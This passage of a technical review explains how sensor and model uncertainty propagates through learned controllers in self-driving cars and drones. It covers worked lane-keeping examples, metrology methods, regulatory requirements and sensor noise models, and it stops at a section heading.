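# Measuring how sensor and model uncertainty affects the decisions of learned autonomous systems

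## Where uncertainty enters a learned controller and what propagating it means

A learned controller is a system that moves a car, drone or robot using at least one model trained on data. It outputs a command, such as a steering angle or a velocity. The command depends on sensor readings, which always contain some error, and on a model trained on a limited number of examples. A slightly different reading or training set would have produced a different command. Uncertainty propagation starts from a description of the possible errors in the readings and the model, and derives the range of commands that could follow, with their probabilities. It then works out how those commands affect the outcome, such as whether the car stays in its lane or the drone gets through the gate. The methods come from statistics, control engineering and metrology, the science of measurement.

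### The loop and its modules

A self-driving car repeats one cycle many times a second. A camera turns light from the scene into an array of pixel values, and other sensors such as radar add their own readings. Perception software converts the readings into a description of where the lane runs, what objects are near, and where the car is. Prediction software estimates how other road users will move. A planner picks a path, and a final stage converts it into steering and braking commands. These commands move the car, so they partly determine where the sensors take their next readings.

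Engineers call this closed-loop operation. In open-loop operation, they replay recorded readings through the same software, which still computes commands, but the commands don't affect what the camera sees next. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies of machines that join software to physical processes, divides the cycle into five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. Problems can arise in communication and actuation too, since messages can arrive late and motors may not fully carry out commands. According to the survey, errors in estimating the present state carry over into predictions of future states, then into decisions and finally into movement.

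Designers build the software between sensor and command in two main ways. One is a chain of modules, each with a defined job. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes such a chain as functions f₁ to fₙ. Module i produces an output yᵢ and, if designed to, an uncertainty measure σᵢ, which may be a single number or a distribution. The next module receives both, and the last module outputs the command. The paper's driving example has three modules, and only the first, which forecasts other vehicles' movements, is a neural network.

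The other way is to train a single end-to-end network from sensor reading to command. According to *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017), a chain of modules is easier to validate because engineers can test each part by itself. But a perception module trained in isolation gets no signal about the final task, and might learn to outline the clouds as carefully as the vehicle directly ahead. Joint training removes that problem but needs a great deal of data. Some systems combine the two approaches, such as the drone in *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023). One network compresses each camera image into ten numbers, and a second turns those numbers into four velocities. The researchers trained the first network and froze it before training the second.

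The choice of design affects what an engineer can measure. A chain of modules produces intermediate quantities, such as the estimated distance to a pedestrian, that the engineer can compare with the true values. In an end-to-end network, only the sensor reading and the final command are available, unless the designers add outputs for inspection.

### Sensor uncertainty and model uncertainty

Sensor uncertainty is uncertainty about the true scene that comes from errors in the readings, such as those caused by glare, raindrops on the lens or a badly mounted camera. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, given limited training data. Many settings of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may fit the training images about equally well but disagree about an image unlike any of them.

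Much of the literature instead distinguishes between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much one learns, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. McAllister and colleagues give an over-exposed image and a featureless wall as example causes of aleatoric uncertainty. They describe epistemic uncertainty as a measure of familiarity, meaning how close a new situation is to those in the training data.

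Uncertainty is classed as sensor or model according to where an error enters the system, and as aleatoric or epistemic according to whether more data would help. Many papers come close to equating sensor with aleatoric and model with epistemic, but sensor uncertainty can also be epistemic. Suppose a camera is mounted with a slight tilt, which shifts every estimate of the car's position 10 centimetres to the left. Nobody knows the size of this sensor error, but an afternoon of calibration against a tape measure would reveal it, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

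| Cause of error | Where it enters | Would more data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise in a dim image | Sensor | No |
| Unknown tilt of the camera | Sensor | Yes, calibration measurements |
| Few training images of wet roads | Model | Yes, images of wet roads |
| A type of network too simple for the task | Model | No, it needs a different network |
| A gust of wind | Surroundings | Not for the next gust |

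Even the answer in the last column depends on the point of view. For a manufacturer of ten thousand cars, camera tilt varies randomly from car to car, but for the owner of one car it is a fixed, unknown quantity. Khan and colleagues similarly count weather as aleatoric when it simply varies and as epistemic when the designers have modelled or tested it poorly. They also list many overlapping labels from the studies they read, including environmental, runtime-context, communication and scenario uncertainty, which different research communities use differently.

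Other classifications sort uncertainty by where it arises. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) traces several of them back to a scheme by Walker and co-workers, which locates uncertainty in a model's context, structure, inputs, parameters or outcomes. In this scheme, sensor uncertainty belongs to the inputs and model uncertainty mostly to the parameters. Context, meaning everything the designers left outside the model, is the hardest to describe with a probability distribution. Researchers disagree about whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts of a network's uncertainty estimate can be cleanly separated.

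### A car in its lane

A small example makes the effect of an error easy to follow. A car has a true offset x from the centre of its lane, in metres, positive to the right. A camera network returns an estimate x̂ = x + v, where v is the error. The controller then applies a steering correction proportional to the estimate,

u = −k x̂ = −kx − kv,

where u is the sideways shift, in metres, that the car is to make before the next image. With k = 0.2, each correction removes a fifth of the estimated offset. The example leaves out the car's heading and the delay in its steering.

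The first term, −kx, is the correction that a perfect sensor and network would have produced. The second is the contribution of the error v. An error of 0.2 m changes the command by 0.04 m wherever the car is. Suppose the camera contributes a standard deviation of 0.16 m to v, and the network's limited training contributes 0.12 m. If the two contributions are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of v is √(0.16² + 0.12²) = 0.2 m. The standard deviation of the command is a fifth of this, 0.04 m.

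Is that a large error or a small one? The command alone cannot settle it. Take an error that stays constant from image to image, as a camera tilt would make it. The car stops correcting when the estimate reads zero, which happens at x = −v. An error of v = −0.4 m therefore leaves the car driving 0.4 m to the right of centre. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it still clears the line by 0.45 m and the passengers may never notice. Further on, a truck has parked on the right and juts 0.6 m into the lane. The spare room on that side is now 0.25 m, and the car hits the truck. Network, error and commands were the same on both stretches of road. (The controller in the example only keeps to the centre; it has no way of steering around anything.)

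Suppose that v is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 m, and stays constant for the whole stretch. The car then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the right-hand line and about a 1 in 10 chance of touching the truck. The first figure is much less reliable than the second because it depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, about which a few hundred test images would provide almost no evidence. The second depends on errors of about 0.25 m, which occur often enough to count.

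Deglurkar and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty measure gets its meaning only from how the rest of the system uses it. The lane example supports this, but there the meaning also depends on the surroundings.

### The problem stated formally

The general problem has the same parts as the example. Let s be the true scene, z the sensor reading, w the network's weights, D the training data and u the command. Three distributions go in:

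- p(z | s), the readings that the sensor might deliver for a given scene;
- p(w | D), the weights that remain plausible after training;
- p(u | z, w), the command for a given reading and given weights. For a network that always gives the same answer to the same input, this is a spike at a single value.

The distribution of the command is then

p(u | s, D) = ∫∫ p(u | z, w) p(z | s) p(w | D) dz dw.

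The integral covers every combination of a possible reading and a plausible set of weights, and counts the command each one produces in proportion to how probable that reading and those weights are. The result is a predictive distribution, which gives a range of commands with probabilities instead of a single command. Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so engineers approximate it, often by drawing samples. Arnez and colleagues write a double integral of this form for their drone, over the ten-number image summary and the weights of the control network. They approximate it by passing 32 samples of the summary through each of five separately trained control networks, which gives 160 predicted commands for every image.

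Multiplying p(z | s) by p(w | D) assumes that the sensor's errors are independent of the errors in training. This assumption can fail if the tilted camera also recorded the training images. The network may then have learned to compensate for the tilt, and adding the two uncertainties would count an error that no longer exists. In such cases the calculation needs a joint distribution over readings and weights.

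The formula also requires the true scene, which an analyst knows in a simulator or on a test track. A car on the road has only the reading. Bayes' rule combines p(z | s) with how probable each scene was before the reading to give a distribution over the scenes that could have produced it.

A trajectory is a sequence of scenes and commands. Its distribution comes from applying the same calculation at every step, together with a model of how the car and its surroundings respond. Pixel noise takes a new value in every image, but the car uses the same network for the whole journey, so the calculation must draw the weights w once per rollout (one run of the loop from start to finish) and keep them. An unknown camera tilt also keeps its value throughout the rollout. Drawing new weights at every step would let the model's errors partly cancel over time, and would usually underestimate the risk.

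The last step is from trajectories to success or failure. The probability of failure is the total probability of all trajectories that end in failure, such as a collision. Deglurkar and colleagues write the corresponding requirement as P(C(u) > c) < α, meaning that the probability that the cost C of a command u exceeds a limit c must stay below a small number α. Their analysis treats each pass through the chain as an open-loop decision, although u may stand for a whole sequence of actions. In closed loop, the cost is a property of the trajectory.

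### From metrology to self-driving cars

Laboratories met the simpler version of this problem first. Someone who calculates a density from a measured mass and a measured volume wants to know how errors in the two measurements affect the result. In 1993 seven international organisations published a common procedure, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which metrologists call the GUM. Its central rule, the law of propagation of uncertainty, replaces the formula y = f(x₁, …, x_N) by a straight-line approximation near the measured values. For uncorrelated inputs it gives

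σ_y² = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² σᵢ²,

so each input contributes its own variance multiplied by the square of how steeply the result depends on it. The factor of one fifth in the lane example is an instance of the rule, and an exact one, because the command there is a linear function of the estimate.

Linear approximation is not always adequate. A 1992 draft of the GUM mentioned Monte Carlo calculation, which works by repeated random sampling, for such cases, but the published text referred only to "other analytical or numerical methods". The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology gave full guidance in a supplement (JCGM, 2008), which defines the propagation of distributions as a method for determining the distribution of an output from the distributions of its inputs. It divides the work into three stages: formulation, propagation and summary. In formulation, the metrologist chooses the output, the inputs,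 the model that connects them and a distribution for each input. Propagation then gives the output's distribution, which is summarized by an estimate, a standard deviation and an interval that contains the value with a stated probability. Only formulation requires knowledge of the particular measurement, and the other two stages are computation.

Metrologists are still working on the limits of the older rule. In *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008*, Bich and Pennecchi (2025) work through the case Y = X₁² + X₂², where both inputs have an estimate of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005. The function is flat at that point, so the straight-line rule gives a result of zero with an uncertainty of zero. Both should be 0.00005. The GUM's first amendment in thirty years deals with such cases, and *JCGM Publications*, the official list kept by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures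 (BIPM), now lists it with the date 2026. The same error would occur if a car were scored by the square of its distance from the lane centre. If its estimated offset were zero, the rule would give a perfect score with zero uncertainty.

The density calculation applies a known formula to uncertain inputs. With a trained network, the function is uncertain too, so the integral above runs over the network's weights as well as the sensor readings.

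McAllister and colleagues combined the two for self-driving cars in 2017. They began from a fatal crash in which a car's perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the planner acted on that mistake. They proposed that every module take in the uncertainty of the module before it and pass on its own, so that modules exchange probability distributions instead of single answers. In their hypothetical example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the road at a junction, and the perception module misses its flashing indicator. If the module passes on only "not turning", the planner has no basis for slowing down. If it passes on a one-in-five chance of a turn, the planner can weigh that chance against the harm of a crash. If a crash counts as a thousand times worse than needless braking, braking is the better choice whenever the chance of a turn is above one in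 a thousand.

The paper called for research and reported no test of the idea. Its authors knew of no study of how a prediction module should handle uncertain input, and they expected the computation to be hard to do in real time. They also warned that approximate methods can understate a model's uncertainty, and that the errors of several approximations may build up along the chain. A year later, *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) used a distribution over the weights of a single network that drives a vehicle directly. Progress on chains of modules was slower. Arnez and colleagues, returning to the 2017 proposal, still found that most systems estimated uncertainty only in perception, and that the planning and control modules downstream usually ignored it.

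## Choosing the output, the conditions and the requirement

Before propagating uncertainty, an assessor has to choose which output to measure, under what operating conditions, and how bad a result to accept. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same car.

### Four outputs

| Output | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the command | How strongly errors disturb the controller at one moment | Whether the disturbance matters |
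| Probability that a decision changes | Errors that carry the system across a threshold | How much harm the changed decision does |
| Task cost | How much worse the driving gets | Rare disasters, if the assessor reports only an average |
| Probability of failure over a mission | How often the task ends badly | Near misses, and the cause of the failures |

The spread of the command takes little computation and can be calculated without defining success. But it doesn't measure the consequences of an error. In the lane example, the spread was 0.04 m both on the open road and beside the truck. A mean and a standard deviation can also misrepresent the commands. If half of the plausible networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average command would send the vehicle straight into it.

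Many controllers contain thresholds, which make the size of an error a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a car brakes when its network estimates that the nearest stopped vehicle is less than 40 m ahead. If the vehicle is 90 m away and the estimate is 60 m, the error is 30 m, but the car still correctly drives on. If the vehicle is 39.5 m away and the estimate is 40.5 m, an error of only 1 m makes the car drive on when it should brake.

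Even then, the wrong decision may do little harm. At 50 km/h and ten images a second, the car travels 1.4 m before the next image. With the same 1 m error, the next estimate is 39.1 m, so the car brakes a tenth of a second late. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it still stops about 22 m short of the vehicle. A car that turns across oncoming traffic because of an equally small error may have no time to correct the mistake. A count of changed decisions is therefore most useful for decisions the system cannot reverse.

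A task cost measures the result itself. Deglurkar and colleagues used two in their driving study. The safety cost was the negative of the smallest distance to any other road user, so a closer pass gave a higher cost. The "holistic" cost combined collision risk, distance to the goal, position and heading in the lane, and control effort. They subtracted from each the cost of a system that knew the other vehicle's future path. Without this step, a difficult junction would make the forecasting network look worse even when its forecast was perfect.

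The probability of failure over a mission is closest to what passengers and regulators care about. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, contrast it with a measure of one component, using the example of an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A network estimates how far the nose wheel is from the runway's centreline. They measure the network by the distribution of its error, and the aircraft by the probability that its actual distance from the line stays within a permitted offset.

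However, a failure probability gives little information about margins. A car that clears the truck by 1 cm on every run has the same failure probability as one that clears it by 20 cm. It makes sense to base the verdict on the probability of failure and to use a cost function or the spread of the command to identify what to fix.

### Operating conditions and a numerical limit

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, leaves the manufacturer to set the boundaries of this domain. The vehicle must recognise conditions including rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog, lane markings and the type of road.

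To calculate a probability, an assessor needs to know how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions can occur. Suppose a car fails on 1 in 10,000 trips in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. In a city where 1% of trips are foggy, it fails on about 2 trips in 10,000. In a city where 5% are foggy, it fails on about 6 in 10,000, so the same car would meet a limit of 5 in 10,000 in the first city but not in the second. An assessor can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each condition, but then needs enough test data for each.

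The requirement P(C(u) > c) < α involves choosing c and α. The limit c often follows from the task. For example, the car has 0.25 m to spare beside the truck. The tolerated probability α is a judgement about acceptable risk and needs a unit of exposure, such as one decision, one trip or one hour. Because the requirement depends only on how often C(u) exceeds c, a scratch and a fatal crash count the same. An assessor can distinguish them by setting several limits, with a smaller α for more serious outcomes.

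### Deriving a requirement for one module

The team that builds the camera network still needs to know how good its own part must be. The first of two analyses by Deglurkar and colleagues works this out from the requirement on the whole system. (The second measures robustness, which comes up under resilience.)

They use assume-guarantee contracts, which pair assumptions about a module's surroundings with a guarantee that the module must fulfil whenever those assumptions hold. For example, a planner's contract might guarantee that the car will not touch the truck if position estimates are within 0.25 m of the truth. Modules fit together when each one guarantees at least what the next one assumes. An engineer who knows the contracts for the whole system and for the downstream modules can therefore work out what the upstream module must guarantee. This step is called taking the quotient.

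Here the guarantee is about probabilities. Let r be the type of situation, such as whether another vehicle is near, and let l describe how the module's stated uncertainty compares with its actual error. The requirement on the system becomes

Σ_r Σ_l P(C(u) > c | l, r) P(l | r) P(r) < α.

Engineers estimate from data how often each situation occurs, P(r), and how often the downstream modules exceed the cost limit for each l and r, P(C(u) > c | l, r). The inequality then restricts P(l | r), which describes the upstream module's behaviour, and that restriction is the requirement on the module.

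The lane example shows how this works. Suppose the car is about to pass the truck, and the probability of touching it must stay below 1 in 100. The camera network makes a dangerous error 1 time in 10. Now add a warning flag to the network and a planner that slows down and looks again whenever the flag is up. A dangerous error without a warning always ends in contact, but one with a warning does so only 1 time in 100. If the flag catches a share f of the dangerous errors, the requirement is

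0.1 × [(1 − f) + 0.01f] < 0.01,

so f must be above about 0.91. With a clumsier planner that still hits the truck after 5% of warnings, f must be above about 0.95. At 10%, no flag is good enough. The requirement on the network's uncertainty estimate thus depends on how well the planner uses it.

The inequality puts no limit on false alarms. A flag that was always raised would satisfy it, and the car would slow down for every parked vehicle.

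A similar conflict appeared in the driving study. The forecasting network outputs an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and one version of the planner stays further from the nearest vehicle as that number rises. The researchers replaced the network's uncertainty with a series of fixed values and left the forecast unchanged. For each value, they ran the planner and controller on 12,452 data points from real driving in Boston and Singapore, which took about 15 minutes. As the uncertainty rose, the system exceeded the safety cost limit less often but the holistic cost limit more often. The system could therefore meet a safety requirement even if the network often output high uncertainty, but this would make a requirement on overall driving quality harder to meet.

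A second planner responded to uncertainty by favouring the centre of the lane. In most conditions, it did best when the stated uncertainty was about 0.5 and worse at either extreme. This is probably because the stated uncertainty changed the balance between the planner's objectives, and an intermediate balance suited most scenes. A system can therefore perform well even if its uncertainty value contains no information about the actual error. However, with the first planner and the holistic cost, low stated uncertainty tended to do more harm when the forecast was poor than when it was good.

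The other system warns landing pilots about vehicles on the runway. A detector marks possible objects in each camera image and gives each a confidence score. A tracker combines the scores over time into a probability that the object exists. For this system, l was the detector's calibration error, the gap between its confidence scores and how often it was right. Large errors in the tracker's probability became more common as the detector's calibration got worse. The increase was sharpest for a simple tracker that treated each score as accurate. Two trackers that used the mean and variance of recent scores were less affected, so a less well calibrated detector would be acceptable with either.

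The runway result is based on only 12 landing scenarios. The researchers also call the "true" probability that an object exists ill-defined, and had to estimate it from the fraction of the object's appearances that the detector found. They chose a value of c for both systems but no value of α, so they compare designs without passing or failing any of them.

The analysis is open-loop, which the paper lists as a limitation, so its α is a probability per decision. Converting that to a probability per hour requires knowing how failures cluster. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If failures were independent, keeping the hourly probability below 1 in 10 million would require a probability per decision of about 3 in a trillion. If a tilted camera made every decision in a bad hour fail, the hourly and per-decision probabilities would be about the same. An open-loop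 analysis cannot narrow this 36,000-fold difference.

### What regulators and standards ask for

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer of a road vehicle must define its own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market, and allows other measures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March, left the figure unchanged. The figure is a total for all causes, and the footnote does not divide it among sensors, models and brakes. To set an α for passing parked trucks, an assessor has to decide how much of the total to allot to that hazard.

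The regulation also sets performance limits without specifying a probability. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. No system with random sensor errors can guarantee that, so the assessor still has to choose a tolerated failure rate.

Sensor limits come under what the regulation calls operational safety, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as missed detections, fog and sunlight. The industry standard ISO 21448 covers the same kind of hazard in road vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Two related documents are ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on the safety case for autonomous products. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

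The 2026 amendment contains a rule about sensor error in automated valet parking. If a temporary error in its estimated position makes a car seem to have left its permitted area, the car may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for valet parking.

The United Nations has taken a less numerical approach. In June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two legal forms. The United Nations (2026) sent the first, draft UN Regulation No. 185, to member countries on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it is not yet in force in early December 2026. The second is a global technical regulation. Each signatory is expected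 to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA.

Meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe both drafts as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", which leaves open how to measure such a driver. GlobalAutoRegs also records a proposed change to the accompanying guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this benchmark. It lists the agenda for a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, which includes the careful-driver assessment, the safety of the intended functionality and end-to-end systems.

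Detailed rules for machine learning in European aviation are still at the proposal stage. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third version of its guidance paper, also a proposal, in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would apply them to the separate branches of aviation. The new guidance paper extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

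In its September 2026 summary of this work, the agency asks for evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, including tests of robustness and checks that the training data are representative. The agency expects the amount of evidence to match the risk. The summary gives no numerical limit for a model's error or uncertainty. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers also lack guidance on defining the operational domain, and proposes a method for this.

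One of the agency's example applications, a Daedalean camera system that guides pilots towards a runway, already has an uncertainty output. AIN (2024) reported that the system gives the aircraft's position relative to the runway, with flags for uncertainty and validity.

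## Describing sensor error as a probability distribution

To propagate sensor uncertainty, an engineer has to specify p(z | s), the distribution of the reading z for a given scene s. It usually has four ingredients. Random noise takes a new value at every reading, while bias stays constant or drifts slowly. Dropouts are missing readings, such as laser pulses that never come back. Conditions such as fog, glare and rain change the size or frequency of the other three. For a single distance d, a simple model is

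z = d + b + n with probability 1 − q, and no reading with probability q,

where b is the bias, n the noise and q the dropout probability. All three can depend on the weather, the light and the distance itself.

### Models for the main sensors

Camera noise depends on brightness. A pixel counts photons, which arrive at random, and the variance of such a count equals its mean. The electronics add further noise that is the same in light and dark. The variance of a raw pixel value is therefore a straight line, as in the noise model of *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020):

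σ² = a·m + c,

where m is the mean pixel value, a depends on the camera's gain and c is the electronic part. With a = 2 and c = 100, a dark pixel with m = 50 has a standard deviation of 14, more than a quarter of its value. A bright pixel with m = 5,000 has a standard deviation of 100, or 2%. Under glare the formula fails, because a pixel stuck at its maximum value hardly varies and carries almost no information about the scene. The formula also applies only to raw values. Later processing in the camera changes the noise and makes the errors of neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

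Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. The usual simulation adds normally distributed range noise and random dropouts, which *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) recommends as a minimum. Real sensors also produce false distances when a pulse bounces off several surfaces, or when one beam hits both an object's edge and the background. Rain and snow weaken the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, write the returned intensity as

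I = (ρ cos θ / R) e^(−2αR),

where ρ is the reflectance of the surface, θ the angle at which the beam strikes it, R the distance and α the density of the weather. A point disappears when I falls below the sensor's noise threshold, so dark, slanted and distant surfaces vanish first. Flakes and drops also reflect light themselves, which creates points where there is no object.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) uses a simple probability model to alter lidar data on a moving car, because one detailed snow model was too slow, taking about 36 seconds per scan. The simpler model keeps each lidar point with probability e^(−αd), where d is the point's distance from the sensor. With α = 0.02 per metre, it keeps 82% of points at 10 m and 14% at 100 m. However, it ignores reflectivity, so points on a black car and a white wall at the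 same distance are equally likely to disappear.

Inertial sensors measure rotation and acceleration, and software adds up their readings to track movement. A small constant error in the readings therefore causes a growing error in the tracked movement. *Parametric and State Estimation of Stationary MEMS-IMUs* (2023) describes ten such sensors recorded at rest for about 100 seconds. The gyroscopes had a median bias of 2.2° per second and median noise of 0.03° per second. Uncorrected, that bias would turn the estimated direction by 22° in ten seconds, while the noise would contribute about a hundredth of a degree. Software can estimate the bias while the vehicle stands still and subtract it, but the bias then drifts. A common model for the drift is a random walk, in which the bias changes by a small random amount at each time step.

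A satellite positioning receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals. If a building blocks the direct signal and the receiver picks up only a reflection, which takes a longer path, the measured distance is too long. Such errors can reach many metres, are lopsided, and last until the geometry changes, so a car waiting at a traffic light may keep the same wrong position. A single normal distribution describes these errors poorly, so engineers often combine a narrow distribution for open sky with a wide or skewed one for reflected signals.

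### Obtaining the parameters

The quickest source for the distribution of a sensor's error is its data sheet. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza, 2019) assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent for each component of the input, and takes its variance from hardware specifications or measurement. Data sheets often give only limits, such as ±5 cm. Metrologists then usually assume that every value between the limits is equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 5/√3 ≈ 2.9 cm. The manufacturer's figures rarely cover a wet lens or an ageing sensor.

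Repeated readings of a fixed scene measure the noise of the actual device. For a camera, an engineer photographs an evenly lit surface at several brightness levels and plots variance against mean. The slope of the line is a, and frames taken in darkness give c. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) applied this procedure to three smartphone cameras, and the EMVA 1288 standard defines the measurement for machine-vision cameras. Dark frames also separate each pixel's noise from its bias. In *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025), each pixel's average over many frames gives the fixed pattern, and its variance gives the random part.

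Repeated measurements can reveal a bias only when compared with a more accurate reference. Lambertenghi and colleagues' test car carries a combined satellite and inertial positioning system accurate to about 2 cm. For a lane estimate with an error of 20 cm, the reference's own error increases the measured error by only half a percent.

For the lane example, a tape measure is enough to establish the car's true position. An engineer parks the car 0.30 m to the right of the centre and records five estimates: 0.21, 0.17, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.20 m. Their mean is 0.20 m, so the bias is −0.10 m. Their standard deviation is 0.027 m, so the standard error of the bias is 0.027/√5 = 0.012 m. The bias is much larger than its standard error, so it is real, but it combines the effect of the camera's tilt with the network's error on this scene. More images from the same spot will not separate the two. Parking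 in other places helps, because the tilt stays the same while much of the network's error changes.

### Errors that persist and errors that vary with conditions

The noise of 0.027 m is much smaller than the 0.16 m attributed to the camera in the lane example. If both figures are right, nearly all of the camera's contribution, about 0.158 m, comes from errors that persist from image to image. Averaging ten images would therefore hardly improve accuracy, whereas an engineer who treated the whole 0.16 m as independent noise would expect the average to be accurate to 0.05 m.

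The engineer can expose this mistake by measuring how strongly the error in one frame correlates with the error some frames later. The standard tool for inertial sensors is the Allan variance. To compute it, the engineer divides a long recording from a stationary sensor into blocks of length τ, averages each block, and takes half the mean squared difference between neighbouring averages. *Noise modeling and analysis of an IMU-based attitude sensor* (2016) tabulates how the square root of the Allan variance changes with τ: it falls as 1/√τ for independent noise and rises as √τ for a randomly drifting bias. The Allan variance cannot detect a constant bias, which cancels out of the differences.

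Grimaldi, Di Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism*, used more than nine hours of data to test an underwater robot simulator. Its inertial sensor had almost nothing but independent noise, whereas the real one drifted. They also simulated a stationary velocity sensor for three hours, with and without a drifting bias. The short-term noise was about 0.02 m/s in both versions, but the estimated position wandered by 0.56 m per hour with the drift and 0.21 m without it. A test lasting a few seconds would not have distinguished them. (They checked the inertial model against a real device, but the velocity comparison was between two simulations.)

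Using one variance for all conditions is a different mistake. Suppose the car's lane error has a standard deviation of 0.15 m in clear weather and 0.6 m in fog, and fog is present 5% of the time. The overall standard deviation is still about 0.2 m, and a single normal distribution with that value gives the earlier 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the right-hand line. Treating the two conditions separately gives a chance of about 1 in 250, almost all of it from fog. An evaluator can check for this mistake by dividing each test error by its stated standard deviation and grouping the results by weather, brightness and distance. The standard deviation of the results should be close to 1 in every group.

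### Artificial weather and real weather

Few recordings of rare conditions exist, so researchers alter recordings made in clear conditions. A corruption benchmark is a set of such alterations, usually at several levels of severity. Robo3D, a lidar benchmark, has eight types, including fog, snow, wet ground and interference between sensors. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) used it to test networks trained only on clean data and scored their errors relative to a baseline network. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) extends the approach to driving models built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. It corrupts camera images, lidar points and the text prompt.

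Other recent work makes the corruptions more realistic. *PriorEye* (2026) overlays real camera artefacts on the input images of an end-to-end driving model. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) keeps a fault's severity constant for a whole simulated route, so that the fault persists as a real one would.

These benchmarks do not yet provide input distributions because they do not specify how often each condition occurs. A label such as "fog, severity 3" often has no corresponding visibility in metres either, and an average over all types gives rare and common conditions equal weight. An engineer still has to match each severity to a measurable condition and determine how often that condition occurs.

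Artificial corruption may also imitate real conditions poorly. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene on both artificial corruptions and real bad weather. Across networks, the correlation between average artificial and real scores was 0.76. For snow alone it was 0.87, but for fog it was only 0.35. Even a high correlation shows only that the benchmark ranks networks in about the right order, while propagating sensor error through a system requires the errors to be the right size.

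*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared detector scores in real and simulated bad weather. A camera-based car detector scored 7.9 in real fog and between 22.7 and 30.6 with three methods of simulating it. In light snow, lidar detection scored higher in real snow (54.1) than in simulated snow (at most 33.2). But the real and simulated recordings show different scenes. The lidar score of 33.2 also recurs under several unrelated corruptions, which suggests that it is the score on the unaltered scenes. If so, the scenes used for simulation were harder to begin with, and the lidar comparison is weak evidence about the effect of snow.

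Models that learn from real weather do better than models based on physics alone. Anand and colleagues trained a car detector on 2,000 real snowy scans and tested it on real snow, where it scored 29.6. Adding 2,000 scans with physics-based snow raised the score to 30.4. Adding 2,000 scans with intensities from their learned model instead raised it to 37.7, and adding 2,000 more real scans raised it to 45.2. The learned model therefore improved the score about half as much as real data did.

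The best check is to run the same network in the real and the artificial version of a condition, if possible on the same road. Lambertenghi and colleagues come close to this. Their camera-based steering network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity but failed all three runs with real raindrops, although those runs used a longer version of the route. Artificial corruptions can still be useful for training when they are not accurate enough to measure a network's risk. After retraining on them, the network completed all 12 runs with real mud, raindrops, low sun and wet ground, where the original had completed one.

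### Perception error models

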